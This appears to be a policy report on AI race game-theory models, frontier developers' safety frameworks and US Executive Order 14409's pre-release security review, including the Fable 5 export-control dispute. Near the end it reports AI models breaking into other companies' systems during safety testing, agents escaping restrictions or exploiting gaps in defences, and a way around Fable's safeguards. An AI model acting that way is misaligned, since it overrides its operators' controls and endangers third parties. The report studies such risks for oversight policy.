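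Each of n teams has a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. A team can therefore win by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions. Going from complete safety to no precautions raises a team's score by one point, so if µ is 4, differences in capability can matter four times as much as precautions.

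The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety doesn't affect these probabilities. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

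Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). When µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

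If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, but the most capable team still wins, so a dangerous winner is likely only when every team is weak.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. This isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ is larger than e. The leader therefore takes more precautions the larger its lead, up to that maximum, and none at all if the two teams are tied.

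Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

With µ = 2, the formulas give these results:

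| Enmity | Teams | Nobody's known | Only their own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. For example, when the importance of capability (µ) is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

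Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Once teams know their own capability, it is less clear whether they should also know one another's. In the table, the risk is the same or higher when all capabilities are public. But with two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, it is lower, at 42% compared with 56% when each team knows only its own capability.

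American frontier developers are closest to the case where everyone knows everyone's capability, because their AI systems' scores are public. In this model, a leader with a margin as small as OpenAI's over Anthropic in mid-2026 should take almost no precautions. Both companies do test their AI systems, so they must have reasons for care that the model omits, such as lawsuits, reputation, the next release or their own fear of the technology.

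The paper's main suggestion for reducing the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. A government that also wants low prices and new entrants would find this difficult. It could instead set a legal minimum for safety, which would leave the number of teams unchanged. If every team had to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%. But the winner might be a team that the law doesn't reach, and that team could win precisely because it takes fewer precautions.

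### Later models

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states competing over a dangerous military technology. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. In the model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. If this also holds for AI, publishing test scores could reduce competition with China, where the gap is several months, and intensify it between OpenAI and Anthropic.

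*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another analysis of rival states, finds that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable. This does not hold for highly hostile rivals. An American lead is therefore not enough to ensure that China will be careful, and measures that increase the lead could also increase the hostility.

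*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the result is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they can expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it also makes the result more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size. A government therefore can't assume that giving every developer more computing power would improve safety.

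In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh examine when firms would voluntarily stop development. In their model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is small compared with the profit from further development, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is large, each firm prefers to stop as long as the other does too.

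The incentives change if a developer that skips the test alone earns 45 instead of 70, perhaps because its untested model is likely to fail in public. A now does better by testing if B tests (50 against 45), but still does better by skipping if B skips (35 against 20). Both companies will test if each is confident that the other will, so a government may only need to provide that confidence. A voluntary review with credible reports on who took part could be enough here, but would not be enough in the original dilemma.

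Some executives describe their position in this second way. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives can give such answers without their companies giving anything up, as long as nobody expects the others to pause.

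A firm's confidence that its rival will stop depends on how quickly it learns what the rival is doing and whether it thinks the rival is rational. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, or trust between them is low, the race can continue until disaster is certain. At moderate levels of trust, faster news can make things worse at first, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

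In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the best AI gets ahead of it. Firms can "pace", which roughly means that the leader waits for safety research to catch up. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is.

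According to the paper, pacing earns both firms more than racing only if the risk rate of racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that racing brings. Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of development, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which it falls with its rival's. If profits would grow by 20% a year with both firms racing, and safety research moves at half the top speed, pacing is more profitable only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least about 10% a year. Most people would want restraint at a much lower risk, so self-interest is a weak safeguard even when the companies themselves would suffer from the disaster.

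Faster safety research makes pacing easier, which is an argument for the government to fund it. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its best AI until release can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy because the teams in their analysis choose once and can't react to one another. Developers that release a new model every few months can react, so the newer result probably fits them better. It also suggests that confidential security review could have a drawback. If the review delays a model's release and its capabilities stay secret until then, rivals have to wait longer to learn about them.

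There is much less evidence from real behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher payoff. But unsafe choices added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

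The researchers predicted that players would be more careful under a maximum risk of 90% than under 60%, but they behaved alike under both. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and this finding held across several versions of the analysis. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions.

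The study's title thus highlights one of its less certain findings, and the researchers found both patterns only after their planned tests had failed. The volunteers were also not running companies with lawyers, customers and shareholders. Still, if developers copy each other's shortcuts, as the volunteers did, a rule that prevents the first shortcut could prevent several later ones.

### How far the assumptions hold

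Most of these models assume a race with a finish line. The AI market has not had one so far, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept growing while taking turns in the lead. Askell and colleagues say AI may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but never finish. They also note that latecomers can have the advantage in some markets because they learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If being first is worth little, developers gain less by skipping a test, and the dilemma may disappear.

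A perpetual race can still be dangerous. A company that is a few weeks behind at every release is always tempted to make up the time. It may also believe that a decisive breakthrough is near, and then it will act as if the race had a finishing line even if it doesn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of countries that might build superintelligence, treats the winner's advantage as a variable that runs from no advantage to winner-takes-all, which is more realistic than assuming a single winner. But it models only two choices for governments, to pause completely or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and most real policy lies between them.

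Safety work does not always slow development either. Engineers can run some tests while they are still building the model, and a fault found early is cheaper to fix than one that forces a recall. Carelessness can also cause delays if it leads the government to act. A developer whose model worries officials may lose weeks of sales, as Anthropic did under export controls in June 2026, whether or not the worry was justified. The argument about racing needs only the weaker assumption, which Askell and colleagues state, that money spent on safety adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. This is plausible for a final month of testing on a finished model, but less so for basic reliability, which customers pay for anyway.

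For policy, the most important assumption is about who suffers the harm. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster ruins every competitor, so each company has a selfish reason to avoid it. In the experiment, the harm falls on the player who took the risk. Cyberattacks often fit neither description. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the developer's profits might barely change, so it has little financial reason to hold back, even if its rivals do. Liability rules can make the developer pay for some of the damage. A required test can protect the hospital before an attack happens, but only if the test can detect the danger.

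The models are therefore most useful for matching remedies to problems. Where companies would all like to test but don't trust one another, reliable information about one another's testing may be enough. Where each company gains by skipping tests regardless of what the others do, the government needs a penalty or a binding rule. Where the harm falls on people outside the companies, an agreement among the companies could fail to reduce the danger, because they may agree to too little testing.

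### What the companies have written about their rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy on the most serious risks of its models. In the version announced in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line.

Under the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably more protective than the rival's. These conditions rule out simply copying the least careful competitor, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, when it has a commercial reason to say yes. In a later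 document on its compliance with Californian and European law, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Until then, it had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, in the words of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did.

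Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), calls this a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

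The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix on competitors covers "highly capable" models, which are those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument about their own models, it promises to match or exceed their safeguards and to delay its model until it does.

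In promising to wait while ahead, Anthropic closely resembles the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which uses its lead to take more care over safety and can't do so in a tie. Leads have been so short that Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that it could wait safely. The promise to match careful competitors is also hard to trigger, because a company can't easily learn how well its rivals have contained their risks. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. It says that it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but doesn't promise one.

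The government could supply some of the missing evidence. If it reviewed every developer's models by the same standard and told all the developers which ones had passed, Anthropic could better judge whether its condition was met. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. Such a system would benefit the company by binding competitors to precautions that Anthropic says it already intends to take, but it would also solve the problem that the policy describes.

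Both companies have therefore said in writing that a rival's behaviour can change their own safeguards. These statements are better evidence of competitive pressure than a mathematical model, because the companies chose the wording and accepted criticism for it, but they are not evidence that either company has raced. A company can write an exception that it never uses, or cut a test short without mentioning its policy. It may also cite competition as a convenient reason to drop a promise that had become burdensome for other reasons.

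OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly gives outsiders something to check, but if the company announces nothing, they can't tell whether it has never used the clause or has used it without saying so. To find out whether a developer cut testing because of competition, an investigator would need to know which tests it had planned before a release, which it dropped or shortened, and what its managers knew about a rival's launch date when they decided.

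## Security review before release: what Executive Order 14409 sets up

In a security review, the government tests a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before wide release. The tests give officials their own evidence about the model, but the legal measure behind the tests determines what officials can do with that evidence. In the dispute over Executive Order 14409, people often confuse four such measures.

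### Four kinds of measure

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Under a duty to report, the developer must tell the government about the model and the results of its own tests, but can release the model whenever it likes. Under a voluntary testing agreement, government staff test the model themselves, but the developer can leave the agreement, and officials can't use it to block the release. Under a licensing rule, the developer can't release the model to anyone until an agency approves. The United States has a rule like this for new medicines but not for AI models.

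An export control requires a licence only before foreign persons receive the model, so in theory the developer can still sell to Americans. But a public chatbot has users all over the world, and giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A developer that can't reliably sort its users by nationality may have to withdraw the model from everyone, so an export control can work much like a ban on release.

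| Measure | Can the developer legally refuse? | Can the government stop a release? | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report tests | No | No | Order 14110, 2023 to 2025 |
| Voluntary testing | Yes | No | CAISI's agreements, since 2024 |
| Licence to release | No | Yes | New medicines |
| Export control | No | Yes, to foreign persons | Advanced chips; Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 |

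On paper, Order 14409 is a form of voluntary testing. What it costs a company to refuse in practice is a separate matter.

### Reporting and testing before the order

President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report their training plans, how they protected model parameters from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Biden could impose it without a new statute because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order in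 January 2025.

A threshold based on the number of calculations used in training lets a developer know before training starts whether the duty will apply. It is a rougher guide to danger, because developers keep getting more capability out of the same computing power and can distil a large model into a small one that falls below the threshold.

Voluntary testing began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI the following year. The agreements gave the institute access to new models and provided for joint research on how to test models and reduce their risks. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, but Meta did not. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported the new agreements and called them a sharp change from the White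 House's earlier emphasis on speed.

The value of voluntary tests depends on the testers, and CAISI has had a difficult year. Its budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report published by América TeVé. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

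The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money.

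### How the order came about

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. These are flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before others got a similar tool. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), also mentions OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a reason for the administration's change of mind.

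That spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made review before release mandatory. The draft that Trump was due to sign in May would have given the government 90 days with each model, though it is unclear whether review was still mandatory under that draft.

Trump called off the signing, reportedly because he worried that the order could make the country lose its lead over China. *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026), from the compliance newsletter Tech Jacks Solutions, dates the cancellation to 21 May and mentions reports, which the White House did not confirm, that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had lobbied against the order. Musk and Zuckerberg had a stake in the outcome because both run companies that develop frontier models.

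Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The typical stay at the top of Epoch's index is longer than 30 days but shorter than 90. But testers have only a third of the time a 90-day review would have given them to find out what the model can do.

Making the review voluntary changed developers' incentives more than shortening it did. If two rivals can each decline the review, they are still tempted to skip testing, unless refusing would hurt them for some other reason.

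### Section 3 from the text

Section 3 of the order covers the review. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, until 1 August (60 days) to set it up.

The agencies must develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The public does not see the tests or the threshold, but the agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

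If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks worry it most. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export-control rules have set public thresholds for decades, such as encryption key lengths, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. She suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review and could plan their launches around it without learning anything about the tests. Such a screen would flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but the NSA could still use its own tests to make the final decision.

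**The designation.** The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon. In the order's text on the White House website, "determination" seems to mean the choice of threshold, but most analysts take it to include the decision on each model as well. NIST's director helps to design the process but is not listed among the people to consult about the determination.

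Under this broader reading, one official sets the standard and also judges whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they don't depend on the developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which developers are already short of, but it could protect a developer from a mistaken designation.

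**Government access.** The developer then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to "release such models to other trusted partners". A trusted partner is an organisation that gets a covered frontier model before its general release. Many reports leave out the trusted-partner stage. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes access for up to 30 days "before release", which readers will naturally take to mean public release. Under the order, public release comes after the partners have had the model for a period that the order does not limit.

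The order doesn't require officials to reach a verdict within the 30 days, or at all. It sets no standard for passing and no procedure for handling a model that turns out to be dangerous. It also doesn't require a new review when a developer updates a covered model, although developers now release new versions every few months.

The government must protect the model with "appropriate" measures for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Mondaq notes that the agencies were to settle the details later, including how to protect the model's parameters and trade secrets. The details matter to developers because a thief who copied the parameters could run the model without paying for its training. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law or on a contract with the agency.

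The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order has no criteria for choosing them and no rule for resolving disagreements. Section 2 gives some idea of who they might be, since it directs the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get access to covered models where appropriate. Its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish selection criteria based on a partner's function.

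The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government gets the model before the partners do and has a say in who they are.

Under the order's licensing clause, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for new models, which leaves officials' powers under other laws untouched. Summaries of the order often overstate this clause. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, omits the words "in this section", and *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), a law-firm analysis in the National Law Review, calls the clause an explicit prohibition.

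### A model's path to release

A hypothetical developer could go through the process in early 2027 as follows. The order sets only the 30-day maximum, so the other intervals are guesses.

| Date | Step | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether its unfinished model is covered | None |
| 18 January | The NSA's director decides that it is | None |
| 1 February | The government gets access to the model | Up to 30 days before the partners |
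| During February | The developer and officials choose the trusted partners | None |
| 3 March | A bank, a power company and a hospital group get access | None |
| 14 April | The developer releases the model to the public | None |

The public gets the model 72 days after the government does and 100 days after the developer's first enquiry. If the 30 days ran before public release, as many reports suggest, the government would get access on 15 March, and the partners would have to do their work within those 30 days.

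The process delays the model by up to 72 days, depending on when the developer would otherwise have released it. If the developer had already planned to give partners six weeks with the model, as a careful company might with a tool for finding software flaws, the review adds at most 30 days. It adds less if engineers are still finishing the model in February. But if the developer was ready to sell to the public on 1 February, it loses the full 72 days, which is longer than most models have stayed at the top of Epoch's index. The effect on competition depends heavily on the partner stage, although the argument over the order has mostly been about the 30 days.

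If the NSA decides in January that the model is below the threshold, the developer has nothing more to do under the order. The developer can also withdraw at any step without a penalty under the order.

Suppose instead that the testers find in February that the model can shut down power stations. The order gives them no authority to stop the release. They can ask the developer for stronger safeguards or a longer partner stage, as the government did when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's launch. They can also use another law, as Commerce did with its export controls on Fable 5, or let the release go ahead.

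### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had to turn section 3 into a working procedure. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said they had completed the framework by the deadline, and on 4 August officials went through it with companies in Washington. Trump had told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the meeting, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The same article reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so the companies may have known roughly what to expect.

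The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and the order doesn't require it to, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and there have been no reports of its release since. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who described the August meetings to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

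According to these people, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either criterion. The order differs slightly, covering a model if it passes a cyber threshold. The framework's wording might bring in other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but might also leave out a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else.

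The framework excludes open models, although the order did not distinguish between open and closed ones. A check before release matters more for open models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if testers missed something but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The exclusion is therefore hard to justify on security grounds alone.

There are practical reasons for the exclusion, though. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to submit them to the NSA. The consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Reviewing only the American open models could delay them while their Chinese competitors stayed on the market. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the day after the meeting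 that the administration was nevertheless considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access during the 30 days, but it is unclear whether this means officials or the developer's staff. Limiting officials' access would protect trade secrets, while limiting the staff's access would make the review much more disruptive for the developer, because its engineers could not fully use their best model while they waited.

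Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more reliable, since later training can change a model's capabilities. It also makes delay more likely, because a developer with an almost finished model has less work left to do during the review. Testing an unfinished model early and then briefly checking the final version might shorten the wait, but it would mean testing twice.

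Officials from different parts of the administration would take part in the review, so no single office would be in charge. A developer that disagreed with the result might not know whom to persuade. Companies with less advanced models would probably not take part.

### What the order leaves out

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. Biden's Order 14110 had covered biological risk through its definition of models of concern and its lower threshold for models trained on biological data. CAISI can still test for biological dangers if the developer agrees. According to Crowell & Moring, six companies also promised in the September accord to monitor their own models for biosecurity and chemical threats. That leaves most of the checking to the companies and the auditors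 they hire.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operator's instructions or escapes its restrictions, is missing too. In early August Meta became the third big developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. A review shortly before release can come too late to prevent such accidents, because they happen while the developer is still testing the model.

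NIST, the NSA and CISA addressed this danger separately on 16 October, with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies defined a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. An agent that made an unauthorised payment could qualify, but an agent that followed an attacker's hidden instructions would not, because someone had instructed it. The agencies recommend tight limits on what agents can reach over a network, ways to shut them down quickly, and a risk assessment before each training run or test. They tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these defences.

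A company can also use a powerful model internally without planning to release it. The 30-day period in section 3 comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so it would never start for such a model. The model could still escape its restrictions or be stolen. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient. He wants the law to require companies to report incidents, and he wants the government to have the power to investigate serious ones and more insight into how companies use models internally.

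A developer can also gain on its rivals without releasing anything, by using its best model internally to write code and run experiments for the next one. If review makes release slower or less certain, developers have more reason to keep their models in-house for longer. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem by requiring disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

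## When a voluntary review becomes compulsory

Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that declines a security review. But in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models and OpenAI cut back a launch after officials objected to their plans. A company therefore can't tell from the order's wording alone whether it is free to refuse.

### What refusing costs

A review is voluntary for a company if the company can refuse it without serious cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials ask a developer to delay a model by a month, which would cost it $200 million in sales. If it refuses, they might do nothing, or they might retaliate by using another power in a way that costs it $3 billion. A developer that puts the chance of retaliation at 2% expects to lose $60 million by refusing, so it refuses. At 10% it expects to lose $300 million, so it complies. Refusing and complying have the same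 expected cost when the chance is just under 7%, which is $200 million divided by $3 billion.

A voluntary review can become compulsory in practice without an order or even a threat, because a single well-known case of retaliation can raise every developer's estimate of the risk of refusing.

Critics call a formally voluntary review de facto licensing when companies can't refuse it without serious consequences. Some consequences of refusing are a normal part of bargaining. If a federal agency buys only tested models, a developer that declines the test loses that customer but can still sell to everyone else. The pressure to accept is far greater when officials can stop the developer from selling to anyone.

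The harm to the company must also result from its refusal. If officials would have restricted a dangerous model whatever its developer said, the danger caused the harm. Outsiders can tell whether the danger or the refusal was the cause only if they know what officials asked for, when they asked, and what they would have done if the company had agreed.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, including some Project Glasswing partners, according to *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026). Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards. If a user asked about cybersecurity or biology, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead.

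The next day Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be legally able to block or deter dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days later the government blocked Anthropic's models, but in a different way from the one he had proposed.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, call the letter the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

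Officials acted after a partner reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) names Amazon as the partner. Part of the government's case comes from one unnamed official who spoke to Axios and is quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic set out its view of the right procedure in the policy framework it published with Amodei's essay.

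| Issue | The government's reasons | Anthropic's objections |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness | It could let people without approval use Fable's cyber capabilities | The methods were simple, and other public models had similar weaknesses |
| The restriction | The model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger, perhaps for a few weeks | To comply, the company had to cut off every customer |
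| The procedure | Officials had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed | An agency should treat equally capable models alike, and developers should have quick access to a court |

Both sides could be right about the weakness. A way around a model's safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, and other companies' models may have had the same kind of flaw without being as good at breaking into networks. Judging whether Commerce singled Anthropic out would require comparing the cyber capabilities of models with similar flaws, and neither side published such a comparison.

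The official's account of the failed request links the controls to a refusal, but it leaves unclear whether officials asked before 9 June or only after they had learned of the weakness. Depending on the timing, Anthropic declined either to delay a launch or to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations the government had approved. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had taken part in the talks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials.

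Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Bloomberg saw. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models" and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future ones. The first promise is vague. By making the second, Anthropic gave the government a role in later releases so that it could get these two models back.

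Gold notes that neither side explained what had changed in Fable. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness, or officials may have strengthened their own systems or decided to accept the risk. Outsiders can't tell which, and the next developer in the same position can't learn from the settlement what it would have to fix.

Anthropic's refusal therefore preceded a very costly measure, and may or may not have caused it. The company lost its best product for almost three weeks, just after filing confidentially for a public offering.

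### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it started with a small group of partners instead. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the change on X, calling it "bad news", and said the company was working with officials to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI chose the partners itself or needed the government's approval. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Ghaffary and Eastland report that the administration approved them. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to proceed, and the broad release followed on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

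No one has reported a legal order requiring OpenAI to comply, and the company said publicly that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default." But it complied, and the timing suggests that limited sales, which lasted thirteen days, seemed better than risking what had happened to Fable. When OpenAI launched its preview, the public had been without Fable for two weeks, and nobody outside the government could know when it would return.

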